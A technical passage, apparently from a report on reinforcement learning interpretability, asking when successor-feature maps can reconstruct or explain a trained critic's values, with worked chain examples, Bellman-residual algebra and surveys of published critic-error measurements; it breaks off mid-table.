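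This also provides a counterexample to the theorem as stated. If A has a second action that gives a reward of 8.1 and ends the episode, both actions in A have a value of 8.1, so there are two optimal policies. The formula still shows that the first action leads to B and the second ends the episode, which is enough to work out every row of the occupancy map.

The method needs the states to have different values. In the two-route example, s₀, s₁ and s₂ all have value 2, so the values don't even rule out that a₀ leaves the agent in s₀. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states, almost all reward functions produce no such ties. Rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would produce a tie with probability zero.

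But people don't choose rewards at random, and the rewards they choose can give different states the same value. In a maze with one goal, all squares at the same distance from it have the same value. In Taxi, many of the 500 states are equally far from a delivery and so have equal values. Letcher and colleagues suggest breaking these ties by adding a little random noise to the rewards, which has to be done before training.

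Errors in the critic can make a near-tie as hard to resolve as a tie. Letcher and colleagues show that if the two closest candidates differ by Δ, no method can guarantee the right answer once the errors reach Δ/2. Adamczyk proves that errors below δ / (2/γ + 2) do not prevent recovery, where δ is the smallest gap between the values of two states. In the chain, the smallest gap is 0.9, so recovery works if every value is correct to within about 0.21.

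After three episodes with a learning rate of 0.5, the critic's values for A, B and C were 1.01, 4.5 and 8.75. The formula now gives 1.125 for the state after A, which is closest to the value of A itself, and 5 for the state after B, which is closest to the value of B. In the recovered world, the agent therefore never leaves A or B. An unfinished critic's values may not be correct for any world. No transition probabilities fit the values here, because leaving C earns 10 and no state has a negative value, so C would have to be worth at least 10.

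Letcher and colleagues nevertheless recovered accurate transitions from some quite inaccurate critics, which shows that critics can sometimes reveal their environments. Their method, P-learning, keeps the critic fixed and adjusts a model of the transitions until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible. They tested it on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using a critic trained on four goals. The critic's values had a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

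An accurate model of the arm doesn't explain the critic's errors. Combining the model with the agent's policy would give roughly the true occupancies, and so an accurate map that doesn't match the critic.

### One critic with two histories

A belief map is harder to recover than the true occupancies, because it depends on how the critic was trained. Two agents can have identical critics, policies and environments but different belief maps, even when there are no ties.

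Take the three-episode critic again, and suppose that a second agent first goes through many practice episodes that stop as soon as it reaches C. It updates A and B but never leaves C, so it never receives a reward and all its Q-values stay at zero. Its map changes, though, and the row for A approaches (1, 0.9, 0). The agent then has the same three full episodes as the first one:

| History | Critic's values for A, B, C | Map's row for A |
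|---|---|---|
| Three full episodes | 1.01, 4.5, 8.75 | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101 |
| Many practice episodes, then three full episodes | 1.01, 4.5, 8.75 | 1, 0.9, 0.101 |

Both rows are consistent with the critic because only C has a reward, but the entry for B is twice as large in one row as in the other. Nobody could tell which map is right by examining the finished critic, even if they knew the chain completely.

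### What other information makes possible

The policy, its tie-breaking rule and the transitions determine the true occupancies, which one can calculate by matrix inversion or approximate by forward simulation. For agents trained on a fixed dataset, the reviewer who questioned the theorem suggested estimating the transitions from that dataset. None of these calculations uses the critic, so the occupancies are the same whether the critic returns 8.1 or 1.01 for A.

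Recovering the belief map requires the training history. A complete log is enough because the map does not affect training. The log must contain every transition in the order training used it, along with the learning rates, the discount factor, the tie-breaking rule and the critic's initial values. Starting a map at zero and repeating the updates then produces the same map as updating it during training.

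If the critic also started at zero, the replayed map agrees with it under the conditions given earlier. If the critic started at other values, one can also replay D, the reconstructed value minus the critic's output, starting D at the negative of the critic's initial value. The critic's output is then H(s, a)·R − D(s, a), where −D(s, a) is what remains of the initial value.

An ordinary replay buffer is usually not enough to recover the map, because it discards old transitions and doesn't record when training used each one. With neural networks, even a complete log doesn't determine the map, because the map has its own network, whose random initial weights have no counterpart in the critic. Different initial weights could give different maps.

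For tables, the possibilities are:

| Information available | True occupancies | Belief map |
|---|---|---|
| Final critic and rewards | Not in general | Not in general |
| Exact critic, rewards, discount factor and tie-breaking rule, in a deterministic world where all states have different values | Yes | Only if the map would also have converged |
| Policy, tie-breaking rule and transitions | Yes, without the critic | Only if the map would have converged |
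| Full training log, including settings and initial values | Only if the log reveals the transitions | Yes, by replaying the updates |

### What remains of the impossibility claim

No method that receives only a final critic and its rewards can recover the true occupancies in every environment, or the belief map. Adding the policy and the transitions determines the occupancies but not the belief map, because different training histories can end in the same critic. This result is weaker than the theorem in that recovery is sometimes possible despite several optimal policies, but stronger in that recovery can fail with only one. In their abstract, Yau and colleagues also make the more careful claim that the necessary information must be collected during training. That is true of belief maps, though keeping a log of training would be enough.

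The argument doesn't rule out other methods that researchers have since described as post hoc, because those methods use more than the critic's values. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) runs a fixed policy in a simulator with recorded inputs and learns to predict each component of its future reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also starts from a trained policy. Both methods aim to predict the policy's actual outcomes, which don't depend on the critic, so they can't explain why an undertrained critic returns 1.01 for a state worth 8.1.

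## What a map converges to when it is fitted after training

Someone who has only a finished critic can still start a map at zero and train it by temporal differences until it stops changing. For tables, simple algebra shows where the map converges and how far its reconstructed values are from the critic's. The answer depends on whether the critic keeps training while the map does.

### Starting the map late

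Let D(s, a) again be the gap between the reconstructed value and the critic's output. If the map and the critic learn in step, the rewards cancel and the gap changes as it did for belief maps:

D(s, a) ← (1 − α) D(s, a) + αγD(s′, a*)

This is the critic's own update with every reward set to zero, so the gap fades in the same way that a critic unlearns its values when a task stops paying. Yau and colleagues expect a randomly initialised map to converge eventually, but their update rules imply something more specific. Suppose the largest gap in the table has size g. After an update, the gap at the updated pair is at most

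(1 − α)g + αγg = [1 − α(1 − γ)] g

Once every pair has been updated, the largest gap has therefore shrunk to at most this fraction of its earlier size, which is 0.95 for α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate or never converges. If transitions are random and α stays fixed, both tables fluctuate forever, but they use the same sampled transitions, so the randomness also cancels. The argument requires each pair to have a fixed reward and the agent to keep returning to every pair, since a pair it never revisits keeps its gap.

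If the critic is frozen, the reward no longer cancels. The map still moves towards its target, but the critic doesn't. Define the Bellman residual δ(s, a) as the critic's value minus the reward and minus the discounted value that the critic gives the next pair. The recursion becomes

D(s, a) ← (1 − α) D(s, a) + α [ γD(s′, a′) − δ(s, a) ]

Now every update feeds the residual back into the gap. Unless the residuals are zero or happen to cancel, the gap never closes.

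The chain of A, B and C, with its reward of 10 on leaving C, shows the difference. Suppose that leaving B also used to pay 3, and that the critic trained for long enough to learn the correct values for that task, which are 10.8, 12 and 10. The payment at B then stops, and a map starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.5:

| Episodes since the map started | Reconstructed value of A | Critic's value of A if it keeps training | Critic's value of A if frozen |
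|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 8.61 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.13 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 10.8 |

The map reaches the same numbers either way. In the third column the critic comes to meet it, and in the fourth it doesn't.

The gap closes in the third column only because further training overwrites the critic's older values, including the 10.8 that the map was meant to explain. Training a copy of the critic would preserve the original, but the map would then explain the copy's values.

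### What the frozen critic's value consists of

The map's update uses the critic, if at all, only to choose the next action. Once the critic is frozen, that choice no longer changes, so the map learns the occupancies of one fixed policy. By the usual convergence result, a tabular map then converges to M, the occupancies of that policy in the data, provided that every relevant state-action pair is visited often enough and the learning rate decreases suitably. If the data are a fixed collection of transitions, M gives the occupancies in a world where each transition is as common as it is in the collection.

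The difference between this map and the critic takes two lines to derive. For states, the definition of the residual is

δ = V − r − γPV

where V is the critic's output and P the transition table under the policy. Moving r to the other side gives (I − γP)V = r + δ, and multiplying by M = (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

V = M(r + δ) = Mr + Mδ

The critic's value equals the reconstructed value, Mr, plus the residuals, δ, at all future states, each multiplied by the expected number of discounted visits to that state. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* in a slightly different form. They write the critic's error, its output minus the true value, as the average residual over the policy's discounted future visits, divided by 1 − γ. Since Mr is the true value, this error equals Mδ.

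For the frozen critic with values 10.8, 12 and 10, the map gives 8.1, 9 and 10. The residuals, using the current rewards, are:

- at A, 10.8 − 0 − 0.9 × 12 = 0
- at B, 12 − 0 − 0.9 × 10 = 3
- at C, 10 − 10 = 0

The values of A and B are both wrong, but the residual is nonzero only at B, where the reward changed. A's value is too high by 2.7 because the agent reaches B after one step, so the error of 3 at B is discounted to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The decomposition works as hoped here, since the map shows how much of the 10.8 comes from C and the residual shows which state the rest comes from.

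Suppose the critic is frozen much earlier. It has learned the correct values 8.1, 9 and 10 when a reward of 3 appears at B. The agent then trains for one episode with a learning rate of 1. It updates A while B is still worth 9, so A stays at 8.1. It then updates B to 3 + 9 = 12. The reward is removed, and the critic is frozen at 8.1, 12 and 10.

| State | Critic's value | Map times reward | Residual | Residuals weighted by future visits |
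|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 0 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At A the reconstructed value matches the critic's exactly, even though the critic overvalues B by 3 and its value for A isn't consistent with its value for B. If the critic resumed training with a learning rate of 1, the next episode would move A's value from 8.1, which is correct, to 10.8. Checking agreement only at the states where an agent makes important decisions could therefore miss an error one step away, so the residuals have to be checked along the whole route.

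The identity V = M(r + δ) holds for any critic, even one filled with random values, because δ is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. It also holds for any policy, as long as M and δ both use that policy. We can read r + δ as the rewards for which the critic would be exactly right. For example, the critic with values 10.8, 12 and 10 would be exactly right for a chain with a reward of 3 at B, even if no such chain ever existed.

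A map fitted after training can reproduce faults in the training data if it is fitted to those same data. The blackjack agent's replay buffer, for example, held only two hits on 15, and both went bust. If the critic has converged on that buffer, its residuals there are zero, and a map fitted to the same buffer will show a bust as certain, matching the critic's values. A map fitted to freshly dealt hands would show the true 54 per cent chance of a bust, and the critic's pessimism would appear as a residual.

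### What a residual cannot tell

A residual of 3 at B shows where the critic's values are inconsistent with each other, but not why. In the example, the cause was a reward that no longer exists, although at least two other histories lead to exactly the same critic.

The first is overestimation, as in the earlier case where B never gave any reward but had two actions with noisy estimates of 6 and 12. The critic uses the 12, so A's learned value is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

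The second is approximation. Suppose the critic can't distinguish B from a state outside the chain that is worth 15 and appears equally often in training. The best single value for the two states is 12, the average of 9 and 15, so the critic again learns 10.8 for A.

All three critics return the same values, 10.8, 12 and 10, and have a residual of 3 only at B, but they need different remedies. More training would remove the stale reward, double Q-learning is meant for overestimation, and the approximation error would remain until somebody gave the critic an input that separates the two states. An old transition could have the same effect as an old reward, if B once led to a state worth 13.33. Telling these cases apart would require the training log, several critics trained with different random seeds, or an experiment such as resuming training on a copy to see whether the residual goes away.

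The size of a residual is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. If a critic overestimates every state's value by 100 in a task that never ends, and γ = 0.99, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel, leaving a residual of 100 − 99 = 1 at each step. Errors that switch sign from one state to the next do not cancel, so they produce larger residuals than constant errors of the same size. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount factor, an average absolute residual of 1 is compatible with an average absolute error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

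Fujimoto and colleagues also found in practice that networks with smaller residuals can have larger value errors. For each of several simulated robots, they took a fully trained policy, recorded a million transitions, and trained neural networks to predict the policy's value by three methods. The first minimised the squared residual directly. The second, fitted Q-evaluation, moved the prediction towards a target computed from an older copy of the network. The third used regression on the returns actually collected. Direct minimisation gave the smallest residuals and regression on returns the largest, but the networks with the smallest residuals typically had the largest value errors. Residual and error correlated strongly when the networks being compared were trained by the same method on the policy's own data. A falling residual during one training run is therefore encouraging, but comparing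 two critics trained differently requires the true values.

### Linear critics agree exactly

So far the map has been a full table and the critic an arbitrary list of numbers. A map can better explain a critic's mistakes if it has the same limitations as the critic.

Suppose the critic is linear, meaning that its value for a state is a weighted sum of features, V(s) = φ(s)·w. In general, no weights satisfy the Bellman equation at every state, so temporal-difference learning aims for weights at which the best linear fit to the target, r + γPV, is V itself. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, compare this solution with the exact value function of a linear model fitted to predict the reward and the next state's features from the same features. They prove that the two give identical values. The critic's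 weights are therefore the ones that the best linear predictor of the next features would imply, even though the critic was never trained to predict them.

They state the theorem for a model of single steps. Extending it to successor features takes a little more algebra. Let Φ be the table of features, with one row per state, let Φᵀ be the same table with rows and columns swapped, and let

K = ΦᵀΦ − γΦᵀPΦ

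Provided that K has an inverse, the critic's weights at the temporal-difference solution are K⁻¹Φᵀr. Successor features are values with a feature in the place of the reward, so their weights are K⁻¹ΦᵀΦ. The weights that best predict the immediate reward from the features are (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr. Multiplying the last two gives

K⁻¹ΦᵀΦ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr = K⁻¹Φᵀr

which is the critic. The fitted successor features multiplied by the fitted reward weights equal the critic's value at every state, no matter how wrong that value is. It makes no difference that the successor features come later and the critic is frozen, because neither calculation uses the other's result.

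In the chain, let A and B share one feature, so that the critic must give them the same value, and let C have a feature of its own. Each state appears equally often in the data. The critic's value for C is 10. Call the shared value v. The target for A is 0.9v and the target for B is 9, and v has to be their average:

v = (0.9v + 9) / 2, so v = 9 / 1.1 = 8.18

The successor features of the shared state follow from the same kind of equation. For the expected visits to "A or B", x = (1 + 0.9x + 1) / 2, which gives 1.82. For the expected visits to C, y = (0.9y + 0.9) / 2, which gives 0.82. The reward weights are 0 and 10, so the reconstructed value is 1.82 × 0 + 0.82 × 10 = 8.18, which equals the critic's value.

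| | Critic | Fitted features (A or B, C) | Reconstructed value | True features | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.18 | 1.82, 0.82 | 8.18 | 1.9, 0.81 | 8.1 |
| B | 8.18 | 1.82, 0.82 | 8.18 | 1, 0.9 | 9 |

The fitted features are wrong for both states, and badly wrong for B, where the agent has one visit left to this part of the chain and the features give nearly two. However, they are exactly right for a world in which A and B are a single place and the agent tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to stay or move on to C. The errors are informative because the critic's values fit this same world. A full table fitted to the same data would be accurate, with reconstructed values of 8.1 and 9, but it would not match the critic at either state.

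The agreement doesn't require the features to capture the reward. If leaving B gave a reward of 3 again, the shared feature would have a reward weight of 1.5, halfway between A's 0 and B's 3. The reconstructed value would be 1.82 × 1.5 + 0.82 × 10 = 10.91, which matches the critic's shared value of 12 / 1.1 = 10.91.

Parr and colleagues also show that the residual of a linear critic splits into the error in predicting the reward and the error in predicting the next features, with the second error multiplied by the critic's weights and by γ. In the original example the features predict rewards perfectly, so the whole residual comes from the coin toss. It is +0.82 at A, where the model predicts reaching C too soon, and −0.82 at B, where it predicts reaching C too late. The reward and feature errors can also cancel. For example, a critic whose only feature is the true value function is perfect,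 even though that feature usually predicts neither the reward nor its own next value correctly.

The exact match is easy to lose, because the critic and the successor features must share their features, policy, data and training method. Two small changes to the example show this:

- *Different data.* Suppose somebody fits the successor features to episodes of which half start at B, so that B appears twice as often as A. The expected visits become 1.43 and 0.86, and the reconstructed value is 8.57, while the critic remains at 8.18. Nothing has changed in the critic, the policy or the chain.
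- *A different method.* If the critic had learned by regression on complete returns, its shared value would be the average of 8.1 and 9, which is 8.55. Successor features learned by temporal differences would still give 8.18. Fitting them to complete feature sums as well would restore the match.

A critic that stopped training before reaching the solution has no guarantee either, and some sets of features have no usable solution. Parr and colleagues point out that the fitted model isn't a real set of transition probabilities, and that it can predict future features that keep growing and values that are unbounded.

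*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) both use this result in designing deep agents. They use it to justify learning features that predict rewards and next features, since the errors in these predictions limit how far a linear value estimate can be from the true value. A network's last layer is usually linear, which suggests treating the last hidden layer as the features and fitting successor features to it after training. The resulting values would match the critic's exactly if its final weights happened to be the temporal-difference solution for those features and data. Refitting the final weights to that solution would change the critic. Someone would also still have to interpret several hundred hidden units.

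### How far trained networks are from the true values

No comparable theorem links a neural critic to successor features from a second neural network. The two networks can generalise differently even when they learn from the same transitions. Theoretical work on critics often rules this problem out by assumption. For example, the main theorem of *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly in the region the agent visits. An extension drops this assumption and splits the error into two parts, one from the critic lagging behind a changing policy and one that training cannot remove.

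The value reconstructed from a perfectly accurate post hoc map is the true value, so it differs from the critic's value by exactly the critic's error. Measurements of critic error are therefore useful here, even from studies that weren't about explanation.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made an early measurement of critics' accuracy in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They studied agents trained by two policy-gradient methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the critic's estimates help determine which actions to reinforce. On a simulated two-legged walker, the critic fitted its training targets well, even on unseen data, but was off by about 50 per cent from the true value. A good fit to the targets is weak evidence of accuracy because they contain the critic's own earlier estimates. The critics were still useful, since agents trained with one collected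 almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

Neural networks can be more accurate than this. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments on five simulated robots, fitted Q-evaluation on a million transitions from a fixed policy gave average errors ranging from less than 1 per cent of the average true value, for the walker, to 11 per cent. The two studies measured error slightly differently, but the contrast is large. The tasks also differed, because Fujimoto and colleagues' networks evaluated a fixed policy, whereas the critics in the earlier study had to follow a policy that was still learning, with only about 2,000 new steps per update in standard implementations.

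More recent measurements show that the direction of the error depends on the training algorithm. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) compares DDPG, a method with a single critic, with TD3, a successor that uses the lower of two critics' estimates to avoid overestimation. The figures are averages over five training runs, with a positive number for a critic that is too high:

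| Simulated robot | DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 | −187 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 |
| Hopper | +315 | −23 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 |

A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, and the TD3 agent collected a total reward of about 10,100 per episode, or 10 per step. If the discount factor was the usual 0.99, the true value is around 1,000, so the TD3 critic was roughly a quarter too low. The DDPG critic was about a tenth too high on the same task. These biases are averages in which positive and negative errors cancel, so the errors at individual states may well be larger.

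An accurate map fitted to the DDPG critic for Walker2d would therefore give values that average 391 below the critic's, and one fitted to the TD3 critic would give values that average 82 above. Neither difference would be evidence about where the robot goes. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) reports similar contrasts for a robot arm, whose critic strongly overestimated returns under one type of algorithm and was close to correct, or slightly low, under another.

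*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) reports a critic that almost never overestimates on four such tasks. Such a critic must be too low nearly everywhere, if only by a little, because one with evenly balanced errors would be too high about half the time. Almost never overestimating is therefore different from having almost no error. The critic is designed to underestimate, with a safety margin subtracted from each estimate.

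### Critics for language models

PPO is also commonly used to train language models to reason. In this setting, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. Without discounting, the true value is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. A map for such a critic needs only one feature, "reaches the correct answer", which anyone can estimate by letting the model finish the text many times.

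Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TPPO* for a model with 8 billion parameters. They chose nine points along each response, sampled 128 continuations from each point, and compared the change in success rate between neighbouring points with the change in the critic's value. In one response, the model went from a correct step to falsely claiming that x = 0 was the only solution. The success rate fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over the whole test, the critic got the direction of the change right 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

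Some of this is measurement noise. With 128 continuations, the difference between two success rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.06, so the sign of a small change is often due to chance, and even a perfect critic would score well below 100 per cent. But noise doesn't explain most of it. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues also looked at only the changes that stood out from the noise, and the standard critic's score rose only from 50.5 to 51.2 per cent. Their own critic, which adds up a contribution from each token instead of estimating every value separately, reached 53.9 per cent.

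These critics are still useful in some respects. *VinePPO* (2024), which used the same kind of sampling, found that a PPO critic's accuracy rose to about 65 per cent during training, although its errors grew towards the end of the reasoning. It is easier to estimate roughly how well a response is going than to detect which step changed its chance of success.

For an explanation, however, the steps matter. A map fitted by sampling would identify the false claim about x = 0 as the point where the model's reasoning went wrong. That would be correct about the reasoning but false as an account of the critic, because the critic's value went up at that step, and PPO uses that value to decide which tokens to reinforce.

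### Data gathered by another policy

Post hoc methods often have to work with recorded data, which may come from a different policy than the one the critic evaluates. The values implied by the fitted map can then differ from the critic's, even when the critic is perfect.

Suppose B has a second action that ends the episode and gives no reward. The critic evaluates a policy that always continues to C, and its values of 8.1, 9 and 10 are correct. The data come from an earlier policy that stopped at B half the time. If the map takes its next actions from these data, its row for A converges to 1, 0.9 and 0.405, and the reconstructed value of A is 4.05. The critic seems to have a residual of 4.5 at B, but this is the difference between the two policies' values there. Taking the next action from the critic's policy avoids the problem if the data include enough steps with that action.

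The residual can also be zero when the critic's values are wrong, if the recording lacks a step the policy would take. Suppose the recording contains the steps from A to B and from B to C, but no step that leaves C. A critic with values 16.2, 18 and 20 has a residual of zero at every recorded step, although all its values are twice what they should be. The map has no data for C, so its row for C stays at zero, its row for A becomes 1, 0.9 and 0, and the reconstructed value of A is 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy would go on to visit, a value function can have zero residual on all the data and an arbitrarily large error.

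They measured the effect by adding noise to the policy that collected the data. A noise level of 0.5 means that half the actions were completely random and the others had a large random disturbance. The networks still had to evaluate the original policy:

| Robot and training method | Squared residual, no noise | Value error, no noise | Squared residual, noise 0.5 | Value error, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
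| HalfCheetah, direct minimisation | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah, fitted Q-evaluation | 38.96 | 0.03 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, direct minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid, fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With direct minimisation on HalfCheetah, the residual fell to a tenth of its former size while the value error rose from 3 to 50 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated values much more accurately, although its residuals were over a thousand times as large. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that direct minimisation can adjust the value of an unrecorded next action to make the Bellman equation balance, while fitted Q-evaluation treats that value as fixed.

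A fitted map has the same problem, because each of its components is learned like a value. Minimising its squared residual on another policy's data could produce successor features that have a very low training loss but are far from the real feature sums.

### When the fitted features are wrong

A gap between a neural critic and a list fitted to it can therefore come from either side. Let ψ be the true successor features, ψ̂ the fitted ones, w the reward weights and Q^π the true value. Then

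Q − ψ̂·w = (Q − Q^π) + (Q^π − ψ·w) + (ψ − ψ̂)·w

The first bracket is the critic's error. The second is the part of the reward that the features miss, and the third is the error in fitting the list.

The third can be large even when the features describe the reward well. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested successor features on a simulated walker that had to stand up. The paper compared the predicted rewards and values of recorded trajectories with their actual returns. When the agent received the positions and speeds of the walker's joints, both predictions followed the returns closely. When it had to learn from images, the reward predictions were still good, but the value predictions followed the returns only weakly. Training the image-processing layers separately, to predict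 how the scene would change, made the value predictions follow the returns again. The failure was in learning the long-run sums, so checking only the reward predictions would have missed it.

With a simulator, one can separate the three terms by running the policy from the state and recording the rewards and features. For example, suppose the critic returns 10.8 for A because of the old reward at B, and the map has a single feature, "leaving C", with a weight of 10. If the fitted value of this feature is 0.7 instead of 0.81, the gap is 10.8 − 7 = 3.8. Of this, 2.7 is the critic's error, 1.1 is error in the fit, and none is missing reward. The gap alone could also mislead someone into raising the feature's value until the map matched the critic. That would give 1.08 discounted visits to C, when an agent starting from A can have at most 0.81.

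## Experiments that fit decompositions to trained agents

Researchers need to compare the fitted list with both the critic's output and what the agent later collects to tell whether a gap comes from the critic or the list. Most published experiments make only the second comparison. They split a trained agent's expected future by event, time or type of reward and check the result against a simulator or a robot, which tests how well the list predicts the world but not whether it matches the critic.

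### Forecasts for a fixed policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* has the cleanest test of this kind, because its environment is small enough for exact answers. The environment is a version of the taxi task with a fuel tank, a petrol station and traffic. Every move uses a unit of fuel and has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the taxi in place. Q-learning produced a near-optimal policy in 500,000 steps. The policy then stayed fixed while separate tables, called explainers, learned for 5 million steps to predict six events at each of the next 30 steps. The events include picking up the passenger, refuelling and running out of fuel.

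Each explainer learns running totals. Let F_h(s, a) be the expected number of times that an event happens in the first h steps, with F₀ equal to zero. The training target for F_h(s, a) is

1(the event happens now) + F_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the fixed policy's action in s′. Subtracting neighbouring totals, F_h − F_{h−1}, gives the chance of the event at step h. The explainers therefore bootstrap from their own estimates for a shorter horizon. The agent's Q-values matter only because they determine a′.

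The paper compares these chances with exact ones calculated from the known transition probabilities. The mean squared errors run from about 0.000004 to 0.0006, depending on the event. The largest single errors, averaged over ten runs, are between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions that the policy chooses, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions that it rejects. Errors as large as 0.78 must be rare, because if one prediction in a thousand were off by that much, the mean squared error would be at least 0.0006.

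Errors are rare, but the worst ones are in forecasts for rejected actions, and people's questions often depend on those forecasts. For example, explaining why the taxi goes south and not east requires the forecast for going east. The paper calls its explanations reliable and trustworthy based on these results, which seems fair for the chosen actions and a little generous for the others.

One of its examples can be checked by hand. If the taxi goes south, the most likely times for picking up and delivering the passenger are steps 2 and 7, which leaves six moves before the delivery, not counting the pickup. The forecast also gives the taxi a chance of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If the tank holds just enough for six moves, a single traffic jam will make the taxi run out, and the chance of at least one jam is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.47. This is close to the forecast, which therefore seems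 right about the risk of traffic jams.

The decomposition might still be wrong about the agent's Q-values, and the paper doesn't compare the two. The comparison would have been easy, because the paper gives a formula for rebuilding a value from the events' probabilities and rewards, and the Q-learning agent stores a value for every state and action. Subtracting one value from the other would have measured how closely they agree, apart from any rewards after step 30.

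Patel and colleagues had a harder forecasting problem because the controllers they explain with CrystalBox depend on network conditions. One controller picks the picture quality for each few-second segment of a streamed video. Its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The other sets how fast a computer sends data, and its reward combines throughput, delay and lost data. Nobody has a good model of how a connection will behave next, so the simulators replay stored network traces.

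CrystalBox runs the trained controller on these traces and adds up the future discounted rewards of each type. A neural network then learns to predict the three totals from the current state and action. Some runs start with an exploratory action, so the network also learns about actions the controller would not choose. Each target is a complete sum, so training uses no bootstrapping. The method would also work for a controller without a critic.

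Patel and colleagues measure the "fidelity" of the explanations by comparing their predictions with simulated futures on traces kept out of training, rather than with the controller's own estimates. This report calls that accuracy. The measure is noisy because any single future depends partly on chance. If a video has an even chance of stalling, a perfect prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it stalls. The scores can rank methods, but a high error doesn't necessarily mean a bad prediction.

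On this measure, CrystalBox had lower errors for all three reward types in both tasks than two methods that simulate the future on training traces. One method chooses traces at random, and the other chooses traces similar to the current connection. CrystalBox also answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250. In the video task, the simulations caught more of the large drops in quality than CrystalBox did, but with more false alarms, and they missed every long stall. Most of the traces come from connections much faster than the best picture quality requires, so a randomly chosen trace rarely contains a stall.

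Patel and colleagues also trained a controller and its predictor together. With a small weight on the predictor's loss, the controller performed almost as well as usual but the predictions were worse. With a larger weight, the controller got worse and the predictions didn't improve. Patel and colleagues suspect that a changing policy adds variation to targets that already vary a lot.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains a trained agent without fitting anything. It uses language models to turn a person's question about the agent into calls to explanation tools, and then to describe the results. The agent in the experiments controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. When someone asks what the agent expects from an action, the system runs the agent in a simulator and splits the rewards by time and by purpose, such as keeping a particular tank at the right level.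 A language model writes the code that splits the rewards by purpose.

They chose simulation because it needs no retraining of the agent, and they contrast it with Temporal Policy Decomposition. That contrast is mistaken, since Temporal Policy Decomposition doesn't retrain the agent either and trains only the explainers. Like van der Waa and colleagues, they simulate the most probable future. For the taxi with fuel for six moves, that future has no traffic and ends in a delivery, so the simulation would hide a 47 per cent chance of running out of fuel.

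Kim and colleagues present their result as a decomposition of the agent's Q-value, but they never compare it with the agent's critic. An exact match would be unlikely because the agent uses soft actor-critic, whose critic normally includes a bonus for unpredictable actions as well as the reward, while the simulation adds up only the reward. They judged the explanations only by reading them, and their measurements concern other parts of the system. Given a few examples in its prompt, the language model GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions.

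### Successor features for ranking policies

Testing a policy on a real robot takes time, and a laboratory may have many candidates. *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) fits successor features to policies to predict which ones will do well before running them. It treats each policy as a black box that returns an action for a given image, so it doesn't use any critic the policy might have.

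The features come from image networks that other researchers had trained for general purposes, such as matching pictures with captions. Using recorded robot data, Scarpellini and colleagues train a network for each policy to predict the future sums of these features. They compute each training target using the network's own estimate for the next step, with the next action chosen by the policy. Averaging the predictions over a fixed set of starting states gives one list of numbers per policy. They then fit a regression from these lists to the returns of policies the laboratory has already tested, and use it to predict the returns of the rest.

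The main alternative to successor features is to list the actions a policy takes in a fixed set of states. This can mislead, because two policies that both act at random would have different lists even though they behave alike. On a real robot that inserts gears, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.62 with successor features and −0.55 with action lists. The successor-feature correlation fell to −0.21 when the features came from an untrained network.

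So far the lists serve only as descriptions, and the regression can use them in any way that fits. Another experiment by Scarpellini and colleagues is closer to explaining a critic, because it computes the reconstructed value ψ·w. They assume that no policy's return is known, fit weights that predict the immediate reward from the features, and multiply the successor features by those weights. They then compare the result with the policies' actual returns. Their baseline is fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a single value directly from the same kind of data and amounts to training a new critic for each policy.

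The task is to assemble an object in simulation, viewed from three camera positions. The errors below are fractions of the range between the returns of the best and worst policies:

| Camera | Error of ψ·w | Error of direct value | Rank correlation of ψ·w | Rank correlation of direct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
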